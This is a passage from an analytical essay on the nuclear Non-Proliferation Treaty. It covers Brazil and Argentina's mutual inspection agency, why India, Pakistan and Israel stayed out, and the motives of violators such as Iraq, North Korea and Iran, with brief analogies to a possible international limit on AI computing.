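The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. The IAEA inspects both countries alongside ABACC under the Quadripartite Agreement. Brazil's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a report to that year's review conference, reports 25 Brazilian facilities under this system, including an enrichment laboratory and a pilot enrichment plant on military sites. The two agencies carry out about 60 inspections a year at these facilities.

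In the 1991 agreement that created ABACC, the two governments also agreed with each other, on equal terms, to give up nuclear explosive devices of every kind, because nobody could tell a peaceful device from a weapon. In 1968 they had refused to surrender the right to peaceful nuclear explosives to the superpowers.

By March 1994, Brazil and Argentina had accepted almost everything the NPT requires of a non-nuclear-weapon state. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the treaty had become shallow for both countries, since joining would change their legal status much more than their conduct.

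### Which explanations fit the dates

Relations between the two countries began to improve under the generals. Duarte considers the river dispute potentially more dangerous than any nuclear rivalry, and its settlement opened the way to cooperation. But at first that cooperation helped both countries stay out of the treaty. Duarte says both governments thought joint resistance to the NPT was more important than Argentine fears about Brazil's growth, and they used nuclear cooperation to get around the regime's barriers. Trust explains why they could open their plants to each other in 1991, but not why Argentina waited more than 15 years after the river agreement to join the treaty, or why Brazil waited almost 19.

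The return to civilian rule also does not explain the timing well, since Argentina joined the NPT 11 years after its return to democracy and Brazil 13. Elected presidents had good reason to find out what their officers were building, and Alfonsín and Sarney arranged visits between the two countries' nuclear agencies and armed forces, but both kept their countries out of the treaty.

Economic opening better fits the two countries' decision to accept inspections. Carlos Menem became president of Argentina in 1989 and Collor of Brazil in 1990, and both wanted more foreign trade and investment. Within two years of Collor's inauguration, they had created ABACC and signed the agreement for full safeguards.

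Both countries also wanted foreign technology, and Duarte writes that Brazil's difficulty in buying industrial materials threatened parts of its economy. From 1992, however, the main nuclear exporters required buyers to accept full IAEA safeguards but not to join the NPT. Brazil met that condition in 1994 and had entered two supplier groups before it joined the treaty. The wish for technology therefore explains the safeguards better than it explains Brazil's accession, though some exporters may still have been wary of a country outside the treaty.

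American pressure was most visible in the late 1970s, when it delayed the German deal but did not bring either country into the NPT. It may have worked better on Menem, who sought close ties with Washington. Duarte mentions only general pressure from the growing number of members, but as a Brazilian diplomat he might not dwell on American demands. Diplomatic records could show more about American pressure, as they did for Italy.

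Isolation is probably the best explanation for Brazil's final step. Duarte writes that the country's leaders came to see staying out as a liability, because it cast doubt on Brazil's peaceful intentions and risked excluding it from debates on disarmament. Argentina had already joined, and so had most other countries. Brazil's 2015 report attributes its accession to the easing of tensions after the Cold War and the stronger review process that members adopted in 1995. The treaty's indefinite extension also left critics with little reason to wait outside it, because they could no longer hope it would lapse.

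### What Brazil said when it joined

Brazil's congress approved accession to the treaty on 2 July 1998 on the understanding that there would be effective measures to end the arms race and achieve "the total elimination of nuclear weapons". This condition went further than Article VI's duty to negotiate, but it set no deadline and did not specify what Brazil would do if it was not met. The Presidência da República's *Decreto No 2.864, de 7 de dezembro de 1998* (1998), which brought the treaty into Brazilian law, ordered full compliance and did not repeat the condition.

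Foreign minister Luiz Felipe Lampreia used the occasion to say that Brazil rejected the idea that nuclear weapons "can bring security to any nation". That June, three months before acceding, Brazil had helped launch the New Agenda Coalition, a group of countries that urged the nuclear-armed states to commit to eliminating their arsenals.

Brazil's government has repeated the complaint ever since. In its 2015 report, it called eliminating nuclear arsenals "the only means of correcting the built-in asymmetry between States parties". At the 2026 review conference, Brazil (2026) insisted that the disarmament commitments of 2000 and 2010 were "not historical footnotes".

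Brazil joined the treaty without getting what it had asked for, and it has complied even though it does not accept that the treaty is fair. This counts against the claim that states do not sustain regimes they see as unfair, at least if sustaining a regime means joining it and complying. But Brazil's grievance probably had some effect. Although Brazil had accepted full inspection by 1994, Duarte reports that doubts lingered at home about joining a treaty that many Brazilians considered discriminatory. If those doubts were the main obstacle, they delayed accession by about four years.

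### Refusing the Additional Protocol

Brazil still refuses the stricter inspections of the Additional Protocol. In its 2008 national defence strategy, the government ruled out any addition to the treaty that would widen its restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil (2026) told the review conference on 5 May that such protocols are voluntary and that nobody may make them a condition of exercising rights under the treaty. It also called ordinary full safeguards the verification standard that Article III requires. By contrast, Japan had described full safeguards together with the protocol as the current standard in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Shimizu, 2025).

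Brazil points out that the IAEA has consistently found no diversion of its declared nuclear material. Without an Additional Protocol, however, inspectors have less access to places where a government might keep undeclared material or equipment. ABACC reduces the worry about hidden activity because Argentine inspectors know Brazil's nuclear industry well, but it does not give the IAEA the access that a protocol would.

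It is hard to say whether unfairness is the real reason for Brazil's refusal. In the 2015 report, the government also asserted a right to protect commercial information about its enrichment technology, which it developed itself. Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, which also belong to the New Agenda Coalition, share Brazil's complaint but have protocols in force. Unlike them, Brazil has both enrichment plants and a nuclear submarine project to protect. National pride also matters. RTP's *Lula da Silva defende enriquecimento de urânio no Brasil para fins pacíficos* (2026) reported that President Lula defended peaceful enrichment and national sovereignty on a visit to the navy's nuclear centre in August.

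Brazil has also lost little by refusing an Additional Protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided that its members should sell the most sensitive technology only to countries with a protocol or, "pending this", a regional system of accounting and control. ABACC is such a system. Brazil and Argentina take the rule to mean that they never need to conclude protocols, while some analysts think it implies that they eventually should.

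Argentina has no protocol in force either, and Ban Monitor, which tracks countries' nuclear policies, urges it to conclude one. Argentina's government may have more reason than Brazil's to reconsider. According to NoticiasNet's *El Gobierno busca renovar su acuerdo nuclear con Estados Unidos* (2026), the government hoped to complete a new nuclear cooperation agreement with Washington before the end of the year.

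### Inspecting a submarine's fuel

The NPT does not forbid nuclear-powered submarines, but their fuel is hard to inspect because a submarine may spend months at sea and its reactor is a military secret. In *Making Waves*, Kwong, Dalton and McDowell warn that a government could use such a programme to legally take nuclear material out of inspectors' sight and then work on weapons.

Brazil answers that its submarine will carry only conventional weapons and use low-enriched uranium. This fuel would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because Brazil has enrichment plants.

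Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement requires special procedures for this fuel. The IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2024) describes the talks. Brazil asked to begin them in December 2021 and submitted a proposal in May 2022, and the IAEA presented its own concept later that year. The agency wants to be able to conclude that no fuel has gone into weapons, while Brazil wants to protect classified technology. In September 2024 inspectors tested a method for checking the design of the reactor's land-based prototype without exposing sensitive information. The arrangement was still unfinished that November. Once the parties finish it, it must go to the IAEA's board. In May 2026 Brazil was still reporting consultations to develop the procedures.

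The same IAEA report shows what an Additional Protocol can do. After news reports in March 2024 that France would continue to help with the submarines, the agency asked France for any relevant information under France's protocol. France replied that its cooperation concerned the conventional parts. The IAEA could not ask Brazil on the same basis, because Brazil has no Additional Protocol.

Brazil's grievance explains only part of the argument over naval fuel. Australia, a close American ally with an Additional Protocol, is also negotiating special procedures for submarine fuel. It defended every member's right to confidential talks with the IAEA in a 2025 statement to the agency's board, *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. Argentina is not building a nuclear submarine, but it is directly involved in Brazil's arrangement through ABACC.

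There is still time to agree on one. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the first vessel, the *Álvaro Alberto*, is 13 years late and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year.

### An arrangement between equals

ABACC gave Brazil and Argentina the same duties, so both could accept strict rules without accepting a lower status. They could then join the NPT with few further concessions. Governments that resent chip controls might likewise accept limits on AI computing more readily if they first agreed on them with equals.

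However, Brazil and Argentina might have joined the NPT even without ABACC. Dozens of other countries joined in the 1990s without a similar agency, including South Africa, which had built nuclear weapons.

Brazil and Argentina were also unusually easy to reconcile. Duarte stresses that Brazil saw no direct threat to its territory and had fought no war in the Americas for about 150 years. In the compliance inequality, B was low for both governments, so neither gave up much security by letting the other's inspectors in. Their nuclear industries were at a similar stage, which made reciprocal inspection fair. Duarte warns that other regions cannot easily copy the arrangement. It would be especially hard for the United States and China to copy for AI, since they are military rivals and American chip controls are partly meant to keep China behind.

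## Why India, Pakistan and Israel never joined

India and Brazil both sat on the Geneva committee that negotiated the NPT, and they made much the same complaint about the treaty. But India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998, while Brazil joined the treaty that September. Pakistan carried out its own tests within three weeks of India's first. Israel, the other important holdout, has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons.

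### India's complaint and its neighbours

Jaswant Singh, then a senior adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, made the best-known statement of India's case in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). He wrote that India could not accept a regime that "arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots", and asked why deterrence would not work in India if it worked in the West.

Singh used "nuclear apartheid" to mean unequal security, which is more specific than the treaty's division of states into two classes. He found that somebody's nuclear weapons protected most of the world, leaving out only Africa and southern Asia. Because his complaint was about security, it is hard to say whether he was arguing from fairness or from fear. But every African state had joined the treaty by then, although by Singh's account they were as unprotected as India. Unlike India, most of them had no nuclear-armed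 neighbour they had fought in a war, though Egypt did.

China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. An article from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, recounts that the test led to India's first open debate about building a bomb, with strong demands for one and deep revulsion against nuclear weapons. According to Singh, India looked for international security guarantees and found none. It decided in 1968 not to sign the treaty, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device it called peaceful.

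*Perceptions and purpose of the bomb* (2021), a study of declassified Indian records from 1964 to 1974, complicates this account. It concludes that India's leaders gave little weight to the Chinese nuclear threat. They thought they could use the rivalry between the superpowers to deter China, and they worried about the political consequences of an Indian bomb. In 1964 K. R. Narayanan, a diplomat who would be India's president during the 1998 nuclear tests, wrote a memo arguing that a nuclear programme was the country's only option. His colleagues did not respond, and he submitted it again in 1970. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri asked the British government to estimate the cost of a bomb to help him rebut an Indian scientist who said India could afford one.

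Kennedy, in *India's Nuclear Odyssey*, also thinks the search for protection went better than Singh claimed. India got no formal guarantee, but in the 1960s and 1970s the superpowers implicitly supported it against China, which made a bomb less urgent. Soviet support faded in the late 1980s, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi's diplomatic initiatives failed, and India built a small undeclared arsenal. On this account, security explains the arsenal fairly well but the refusal to sign in 1968 less well, unless Indian leaders wanted to keep the option of a bomb in case the superpowers' support ended.

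Singh gave several reasons for the 1998 tests. He thought the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 had made five countries' arsenals permanently legitimate. China had helped Pakistan's weapons programme. And the test-ban treaty of 1996 could not enter into force until India and 43 other countries had joined it, which he considered coercion. *Lessons from India's Nuclear Tests* gives a more practical explanation, that India's nuclear scientists saw that the rules were tightening and that a test would have worse consequences if they waited. On either account, measures that strengthened the regime among its members seem to have hurried India, a non-member, into testing.

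Vajpayee privately explained the tests as a matter of security. His letter to President Clinton on the day of the first tests mentioned the threat from China and Pakistan but not "nuclear apartheid", as an Indian critic noted in South Asia Citizens Wire. The omission may mean that security was the stronger motive, but Vajpayee was asking an American president for understanding and had reason not to attack America's own privileges.

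### Pakistan's condition

For decades Pakistan's main stated reason for staying out of the treaty was that India had not joined. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told the British parliament in a written answer in February 1980 that Pakistan had linked its possible acceptance of the treaty to parallel action by India (Hansard, 1980). The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported the same policy, and JURIST's *Pakistan reaffirms rejection of nuclear weapons treaty after latest missile test* (2007) quoted a version of it.

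*Arms Control and Disarmament*, from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Pakistan's proposals after India's 1974 test: that both countries join the NPT simultaneously, accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear plants, inspect each other's plants, and agree to a regional test ban. India accepted none of them. Two of the proposals resemble what Brazil and Argentina did in 1991, but India was also concerned about China, and no promise from Pakistan could address that concern.

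Pakistan may have expected India to refuse these proposals. It was already working on a bomb when it made them, having started a weapons programme in 1972 after losing a war with India in which Pakistan's eastern half became Bangladesh. Still, the offer would have been embarrassing if India had accepted it, and Pakistan's governments evidently did not think the treaty's two classes made joining unthinkable.

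Some Pakistanis even supported joining alone. Khan (2012), in *Pakistan and the NPT*, describes a national debate around the time of the treaty's 1995 extension. Supporters hoped signing would bring economic and military aid and a better image than India's, and pointed out that Pakistan could later withdraw on national security grounds. Opponents said the country needed nuclear weapons to deter a stronger enemy and condemned the treaty as discriminatory.

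That second complaint has since become more prominent. According to Dawn's *Pakistan will not sign NPT, says foreign secretary*, Aizaz Ahmad Chaudhry told reporters in Washington in June 2015 that Pakistan would not sign a discriminatory treaty and had a right to defend itself. He also claimed a right to the kind of civil nuclear cooperation that the United States had with India. Khan thinks Pakistan now wants both India's signature and recognition as a nuclear power before it joins. Its objection to inequality seems to have grown stronger once it had a tested arsenal to give up and India was receiving better treatment.

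### Israel's private understanding

Israel's public reasons are about its region. In *Towards a regional dialogue in the Middle East* (2015), a paper for that year's NPT review conference, Israel called for direct talks among all the region's states about the threats they perceive. According to the Jewish Journal, Foreign Minister Shimon Peres said in 1995 that Israel would consider inspections under the treaty only once it was at peace with the Arab countries and Iran. Explaining a vote on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, Israel also pointed out that three of the four recognised cases of non-compliance with the NPT had occurred in that region.

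When Israeli diplomats complain of discrimination, they mean discrimination against Israel, not the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states. Israel (1987) applied the word to an IAEA resolution on its nuclear capabilities. In 2024 Israel was still objecting to an agenda item on the same subject, and to its exclusion from the agency's regional group for the Middle East.

American documents show how Israel avoided choosing between the treaty and a bomb. According to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), Israel had a nuclear device by 1967. In July 1969 two senior American officials asked Ambassador Yitzhak Rabin whether Israel would sign the NPT and what it meant by its promise not to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the region. They had little leverage, because President Nixon had refused to hold back deliveries of Phantom fighter jets. Burr and Cohen (2014)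 found that Nixon overrode a near consensus among his senior officials about the danger of the Israeli programme.

Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir on 26 September 1969. No written record of their conversation is available, so historians infer the terms from later papers. Meir seems to have promised that Israel would not test a bomb, declare one or make its programme visible, and the White House stopped pressing her. In February 1970 Rabin told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that in light of that conversation Israel had no intention of signing the treaty. The White House then ended the yearly American visits to Israel's reactor at Dimona.

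Kissinger did not think Israel's signing the treaty would have achieved much. In *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (1969), he suggested that the United States might persuade Israel to sign by pointing out that the treaty's loopholes would let it continue weapons research. He later argued that if Israel privately assured the United States that it would remain a non-nuclear state, it would in effect be accepting the treaty's key obligation in secret.

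### What a simple comparison rules out

| | India | Pakistan | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main public reason for staying out | The treaty is discriminatory | India has not joined | The region is hostile |
| Main rivals | China and Pakistan | India | Arab states and Iran |
| Terms it has offered or asked for | Disarmament by all, or equal security for all | For decades, joining together with India | Peace with its neighbours first |
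| First known weapon or test | Tests in 1974 and 1998 | Tests in 1998 | A device by 1967, no acknowledged test |

Resentment of the treaty's two classes of states was not enough to keep a country out. Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia and Switzerland all objected to the treaty's inequality or to the nuclear powers' failure to disarm, and all of them joined. The other non-aligned countries on the Geneva committee are an even closer comparison with India, and all seven have joined.

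A country can also stay out without such a grievance, as Israel does. Pakistan is nearly as good an example, because for most of the treaty's history its governments said they would join if India did.

Security is a better explanation in this comparison, but not a complete one. All three holdouts had fought wars with their neighbours, and none had a formal nuclear guarantee that it trusted. Pakistan had joined two American-backed alliances in the 1950s, but the United States imposed an arms embargo on it during its 1965 war with India. Egypt, however, had fought several wars with Israel and had no nuclear-armed ally to protect it, yet it still joined. Dangerous neighbours therefore don't always keep a country out, although every serious holdout may have them. Three cases are too few to be sure, and almost any government can point to a threat after the event.

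The comparison does not rule out grievance as one cause among several. Grievance did not stop Brazil from eventually joining and does not explain why Israel stayed out, but it could still have been decisive for India.

### The best case for fairness in India

India began making its argument long before it had a bomb. Singh recalls that it called for an end to nuclear testing in 1954, a nondiscriminatory nonproliferation treaty in 1965 and a phased elimination of all nuclear weapons in 1988. A prime minister who signed the NPT would have had to defend to the Indian public a status that Indian governments had called unjust for decades. Similar doubts may have slowed Brazil's accession, but in India supporters of signing also had to overcome the military objections.

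The archival evidence supports this argument more than Singh's. If Indian leaders in the 1960s were not very frightened of China's bomb, fear alone poorly explains why they refused the treaty in 1968. Principle and a wish for equal standing may explain part of the refusal. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* traces the 1998 tests to a new consensus that India's security required nuclear weapons and to "a widespread public thirst for international recognition".

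Wanting recognition differs somewhat from wanting fair rules, though. After India tested, Singh declared it a nuclear-weapon state and said that this was a fact, not a status for others to grant. That would satisfy someone who objected more to India's place in the lower class than to having two classes. India also rejected the test-ban treaty, which forbids explosions by all members alike. Singh argued that a ban imposed after the five had carried out more than 2,000 tests merely preserved their lead. This idea of fairness is coherent, but hardly any treaty could meet it while the five kept their weapons.

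Most likely, grievance made it harder for Indian politicians to support joining, and India's rivalry with China and Pakistan meant that few of them had a strong reason to do so despite the difficulty. Nobody knows whether India would have signed if the superpowers had given it a firm guarantee in 1967.

### The price of staying out

The United States punished the holdouts when it did not need them for something more urgent. In March 1979 an American official spoke "in tough terms" to Pakistan's leader, General Zia, about uranium enrichment, according to documents from the National Security Archive. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. The archive's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* shows that President Reagan would not endanger Pakistan's role in supplying the Afghan resistance, so the war took priority over stopping the bomb throughout the 1980s. In 1990,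 after Soviet troops had left, the United States cut off economic and military aid because of the nuclear programme.

After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the United States imposed economic sanctions on both. Pakistan's economy was more fragile, and its government froze foreign-currency accounts as savers rushed to empty them. But the United States had waived most of the sanctions by the end of the year, and it lifted the remaining nuclear ones in September 2001, when it wanted both countries' help after the 9/11 attacks. India remained excluded from most nuclear trade until exporting countries granted it an exemption in 2008. Both countries accepted these penalties to keep weapons that their governments considered essential. Israel faced lighter penalties than either because it never tested a weapon openly.

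Governments that had accepted the rules resented this. The weak response to the tests made Japan's government doubt the strength of the whole regime. In August 1999, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, Japan said that India's draft nuclear doctrine would weaken the regime further. Israel's position causes more lasting resentment. The Non-Aligned Movement (2021) complained that a selective approach to nuclear capabilities in the Middle East undermines the IAEA's safeguards. At the agency's 2022 conference, one delegate accused Israel of taking the NPT hostage with the support of certain nuclear-weapon states (IAEA, 2022).

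No member left the treaty in protest at the 1998 tests, however, and Brazil and Cuba joined it afterwards. The holdouts have reduced members' willingness to support stricter rules more than their willingness to keep the old ones. The United States is partly to blame, because it chose how harshly to penalize each holdout based on U.S. interests.

### Counting holdouts by weight

About 98 per cent of the world's states have joined the NPT, if North Korea counts as a member. That percentage is a poor measure of what the treaty failed to prevent, because India, Pakistan and Israel make up a third of the world's nuclear-armed states and have about a fifth of its people. South Sudan is also outside the treaty, but its absence causes little concern.

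A compute regime could have a worse version of the same problem. Suppose 190 governments accepted a ceiling on the computing power used to train AI models, but one country with large data centres and a supply of chips refused. Membership would be high, but most of the 190 could not have exceeded the ceiling anyway. Because a single AI developer could create the danger, the regime needs the few countries with that capability to join. China, the main target of American chip controls, is one of them, so Chinese resentment would matter more than the same feeling in a hundred countries without advanced AI industries.

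India, Pakistan and Israel had different reasons for staying out, and fairer rules would not have satisfied all three. Equal duties might have made the treaty more acceptable in India. Pakistan wanted India to be bound at the same time, and China or the United States might well ask the same of the other before limiting its own AI training. Israel wanted peace in its region first, and the United States was willing to let it wait.

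## Motives behind treaty violations and withdrawal

India, Pakistan and Israel refused the NPT's rules, but a few other governments agreed to them and then broke them, mostly in secret. If resentment of unequal treatment leads states to cheat, it is most likely to appear among the motives of the governments that broke the rules.

No institution is responsible for deciding whether a state has violated the NPT itself. The IAEA's board can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement and report it to the UN Security Council. The board has made such findings against six members, the first six in this table. It criticised South Korea but did not find the country in non-compliance.

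| Member | Breach and method | Discovery | Outcome | Likeliest motive | Evidence on motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Secret uranium enrichment in the 1980s; a rush in 1990–91 to turn inspected reactor fuel into a bomb | Inspections after the 1991 Gulf War | Board finding in 1991; inspectors dismantled the programme | Rivalry with Iran and Israel, regional leadership | Captured recordings and papers, interviews |
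| Romania | About a tenth of a gram of plutonium, separated in 1985 and not reported | A new government invited inspectors in 1992 | Board finding in 1992, no penalty | Unclear, perhaps prestige | Very little, mostly public statements |
| North Korea | Undeclared plutonium by 1992, uranium enrichment later | IAEA samples in 1992, American intelligence in 2002 | Board finding in 1993, exit in 2003, first test in 2006 | Survival of the regime | Public statements, some records of former communist allies |
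| Libya | Undeclared work from the 1980s; centrifuges and a bomb design from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network | Western intelligence and a ship seizure in 2003 | Gave up the programme in 2003; board finding in 2004 | Rivalry with Israel, prestige | Public statements, interviews |
| Iran | Undeclared enrichment work from the 1980s; an organised weapons project until 2003 | An exiled opposition group exposed two sites in 2002 | Board findings in 2005 and 2025, sanctions, two wars | Fear of Iraq at first, later of Israel and the United States | Public statements; papers that Israel seized in 2018, which cover methods more than motives |
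| Syria | An undeclared reactor, apparently built with North Korean help | Israeli intelligence; Israel bombed it in 2007 | Board finding in 2011; the Security Council did nothing | Probably rivalry with Israel | Almost none, since the government denied it was a reactor |
| South Korea | Small unreported experiments with plutonium in 1982 and enriched uranium in 2000 | The government declared them in 2004 | Board criticism, no formal finding | Scientific curiosity, according to the government | Public statements; declassified records cover its separate programme of the 1970s |

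Captured or declassified records provide substantial evidence of motive only for Iraq and for South Korea's earlier programme. For the other cases, historians rely mainly on what governments chose to say in public.

### Saddam Hussein's private reasons

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that the IAEA was inspecting. The Security Council condemned the attack but imposed no penalty. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapons option, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a determined secret programme. Iraq stayed in the treaty throughout, and its membership made its civilian work look respectable.

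After the 2003 invasion, American forces captured recordings of Saddam's meetings. Using these recordings, Brands and Palkki (2011) found in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* that he expected an Iraqi bomb to cancel out Israel's, so that Arab armies could fight a conventional war to win back territory. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that he wanted unconventional weapons mainly because of Iran, and less because of Israel or his standing in the Arab world. The two accounts differ on which enemy mattered more, partly because they cover different periods. The privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states play little part in either account.

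Saddam did resent one inequality, that Israel had the bomb and no Arab state did. Libya's Muammar Gaddafi publicly made the same complaint. But Israel is outside the treaty, so equal rights among treaty members would not have removed the grievance.

Gaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons programme in December 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain. He wanted an end to sanctions and probably feared being overthrown like Saddam Hussein. In 2011 Libyan rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed him, and North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a trick to make Libya easier to invade.

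South Korea's case raises a different problem of fairness. Its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium to as much as 77 per cent, far above what a power reactor needs, yet the IAEA's board did not report the country to the Security Council. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department at the time, later criticised this leniency as a bad precedent. South Korea had disclosed the work itself and cooperated with inspectors, which is a reasonable ground for leniency, but it was also an American ally, so Iran could easily allege a double standard.

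### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of selling it power reactors. It then took more than six years to bring a safeguards agreement into force, though the deadline was eighteen months. When inspectors arrived in 1992, their samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted.

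In February 1993 the IAEA asked to see two sites where it suspected North Korea had hidden nuclear waste. North Korea called them military sites, refused, and gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March. It blamed a joint American and South Korean military exercise, which it described as a nuclear threat, and accused the IAEA of bias. In May the Security Council, with China abstaining, asked North Korea to reconsider but did not threaten sanctions. Talks with the United States led North Korea to suspend the withdrawal in June.

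The crisis returned in spring 1994, when North Korea unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about past plutonium production. President Clinton's government considered bombing the reactor. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and on 21 October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea promised to:

- freeze its plutonium reactors and the plant that processed their fuel, and eventually dismantle them;
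- remain in the treaty;
- allow full inspection of its past activities, but only once a large part of two new power reactors was complete.

The United States promised to arrange those two reactors, which were less suited to making weapons material, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first one was running. North Korea had been caught breaking its safeguards agreement, yet it got better terms than most treaty members that complied. American officials defended the deal as the cheapest way to stop plutonium production, and the freeze held for eight years.

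The United States and North Korea both fell behind on their promises. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and oil shipments stopped after the November delivery. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty on 10 January 2003. It cited American hostility and the threat of a pre-emptive attack, and still claimed that its nuclear program was only for producing electricity.

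The response to North Korea's withdrawal was weak. On 12 February the IAEA's board voted 31 to none to report the country to the Security Council, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. The council discussed the matter in April but passed no resolution, because China objected. The United States had just invaded Iraq and preferred to deal with North Korea through regional talks. The council first imposed sanctions in October 2006, almost four years after North Korea announced its withdrawal and after it had tested a bomb.

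In the compliance inequality, S was low because punishing North Korea was dangerous for the countries best placed to do it. China feared chaos on its border if the regime collapsed, and Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery. Sympathy with a victim of unequal rules is an unlikely explanation, since no member of the board voted for North Korea.

### Iran before the wars

Iran ratified the treaty in 1970 under the Shah. The Islamic Republic revived his nuclear programme during its 1980–88 war with Iraq, in which Iraq used chemical weapons. In 2015 former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani admitted that the leadership had wanted the option of a bomb in case its enemy got one, though he said the idea never became real. His admission is valuable because it contradicts Iran's official position that it never sought nuclear weapons. The IAEA and Western governments think Iran ran an organised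 weapons programme until 2003.

After its secret sites were exposed in 2002, Iran claimed a right under Article IV to enrich uranium. The Security Council imposed four rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2010. In 2015 Iran accepted much closer inspection and strict limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States from that agreement in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying with it. From 2021 Iran enriched some uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent typical for weapons.

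On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). That same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

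### Two wars and a debate about leaving

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days in June 2025. They destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, complaining that the agency had not condemned the attacks.

Inspectors have since lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which they would normally check every month. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has estimated that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from it if it chose to, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Since the 2025 war, Iran has let inspectors into only the undamaged Bushehr power station.

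On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 18 June the American and Iranian governments signed a memorandum on ending the war and gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. The period ran out on 17 August. By late November the fighting had subsided, but the governments had not settled the conflict.

The war made leaving the NPT a serious subject in Iran's parliament. On 28 March Malek Shariati introduced a bill to withdraw from the treaty, repeal the law implementing the 2015 nuclear deal and support new agreements on peaceful technology with friendly countries. Flatoff (2026), in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, notes that parliament had not met in person since the war began, and that the Guardian Council, which reviews Iranian laws, could veto the bill. Meanwhile, Iran submitted five working papers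 for the treaty's review conference, which suggests that it may not have been about to leave.

In September another member of parliament, Hossein Ali Hajideligani, filed an urgent withdrawal proposal, arguing that after two rounds of attacks the treaty brought Iran only harm. The Egyptian newspaper Veto also quoted his colleague Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who said that Iran would follow the guidance of more senior officials and stay in the treaty. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because even debating withdrawal in parliament could harm the country.

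Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, was less definite. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) quotes him as saying that Iran had not decided whether to withdraw and remained committed to Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons. Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026) reports that on 1 November he suggested Iran could withdraw if hostilities resumed.

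The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, went further on 12 November and called on the authorities to consider withdrawal, review the country's defence strategy and build the necessary deterrent. According to Xinhua, the assembly said that repeated threats against Iran's nuclear capabilities showed that it could no longer place its hopes in the responsible international institutions.

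Iran had not given notice by 23 November, when RIA Novosti reported that the withdrawal bills still awaited the leadership's agreement. If Iran gave notice in December, its withdrawal would take effect in March 2027.

Some analysts doubt that Iran's leaders want to leave the treaty, and think that threatening to leave gives Iran more leverage than leaving would. In DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026), the security analyst Shahin Modarres points out that Iran can already limit inspections without leaving, and that withdrawal would turn an argument about compliance into an open declaration of intent. The three months' notice would also give Israel and the United States time to decide whether to attack. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, adds that withdrawal could complicate Russian help at Bushehr.

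This fits the compliance inequality without appealing to legitimacy. Iran has already reduced p by keeping inspectors out. Leaving the treaty would add little secrecy, would put M at risk and could raise S. A new war could change the calculation if Iran's leaders concluded that the country would be attacked whether or not it stayed.

### Unequal rules and unprotected sites

Iran's governments have objected to the treaty's division of states into two classes. They have also complained, separately, that Iran accepted inspection and its enemies bombed the inspected sites anyway.

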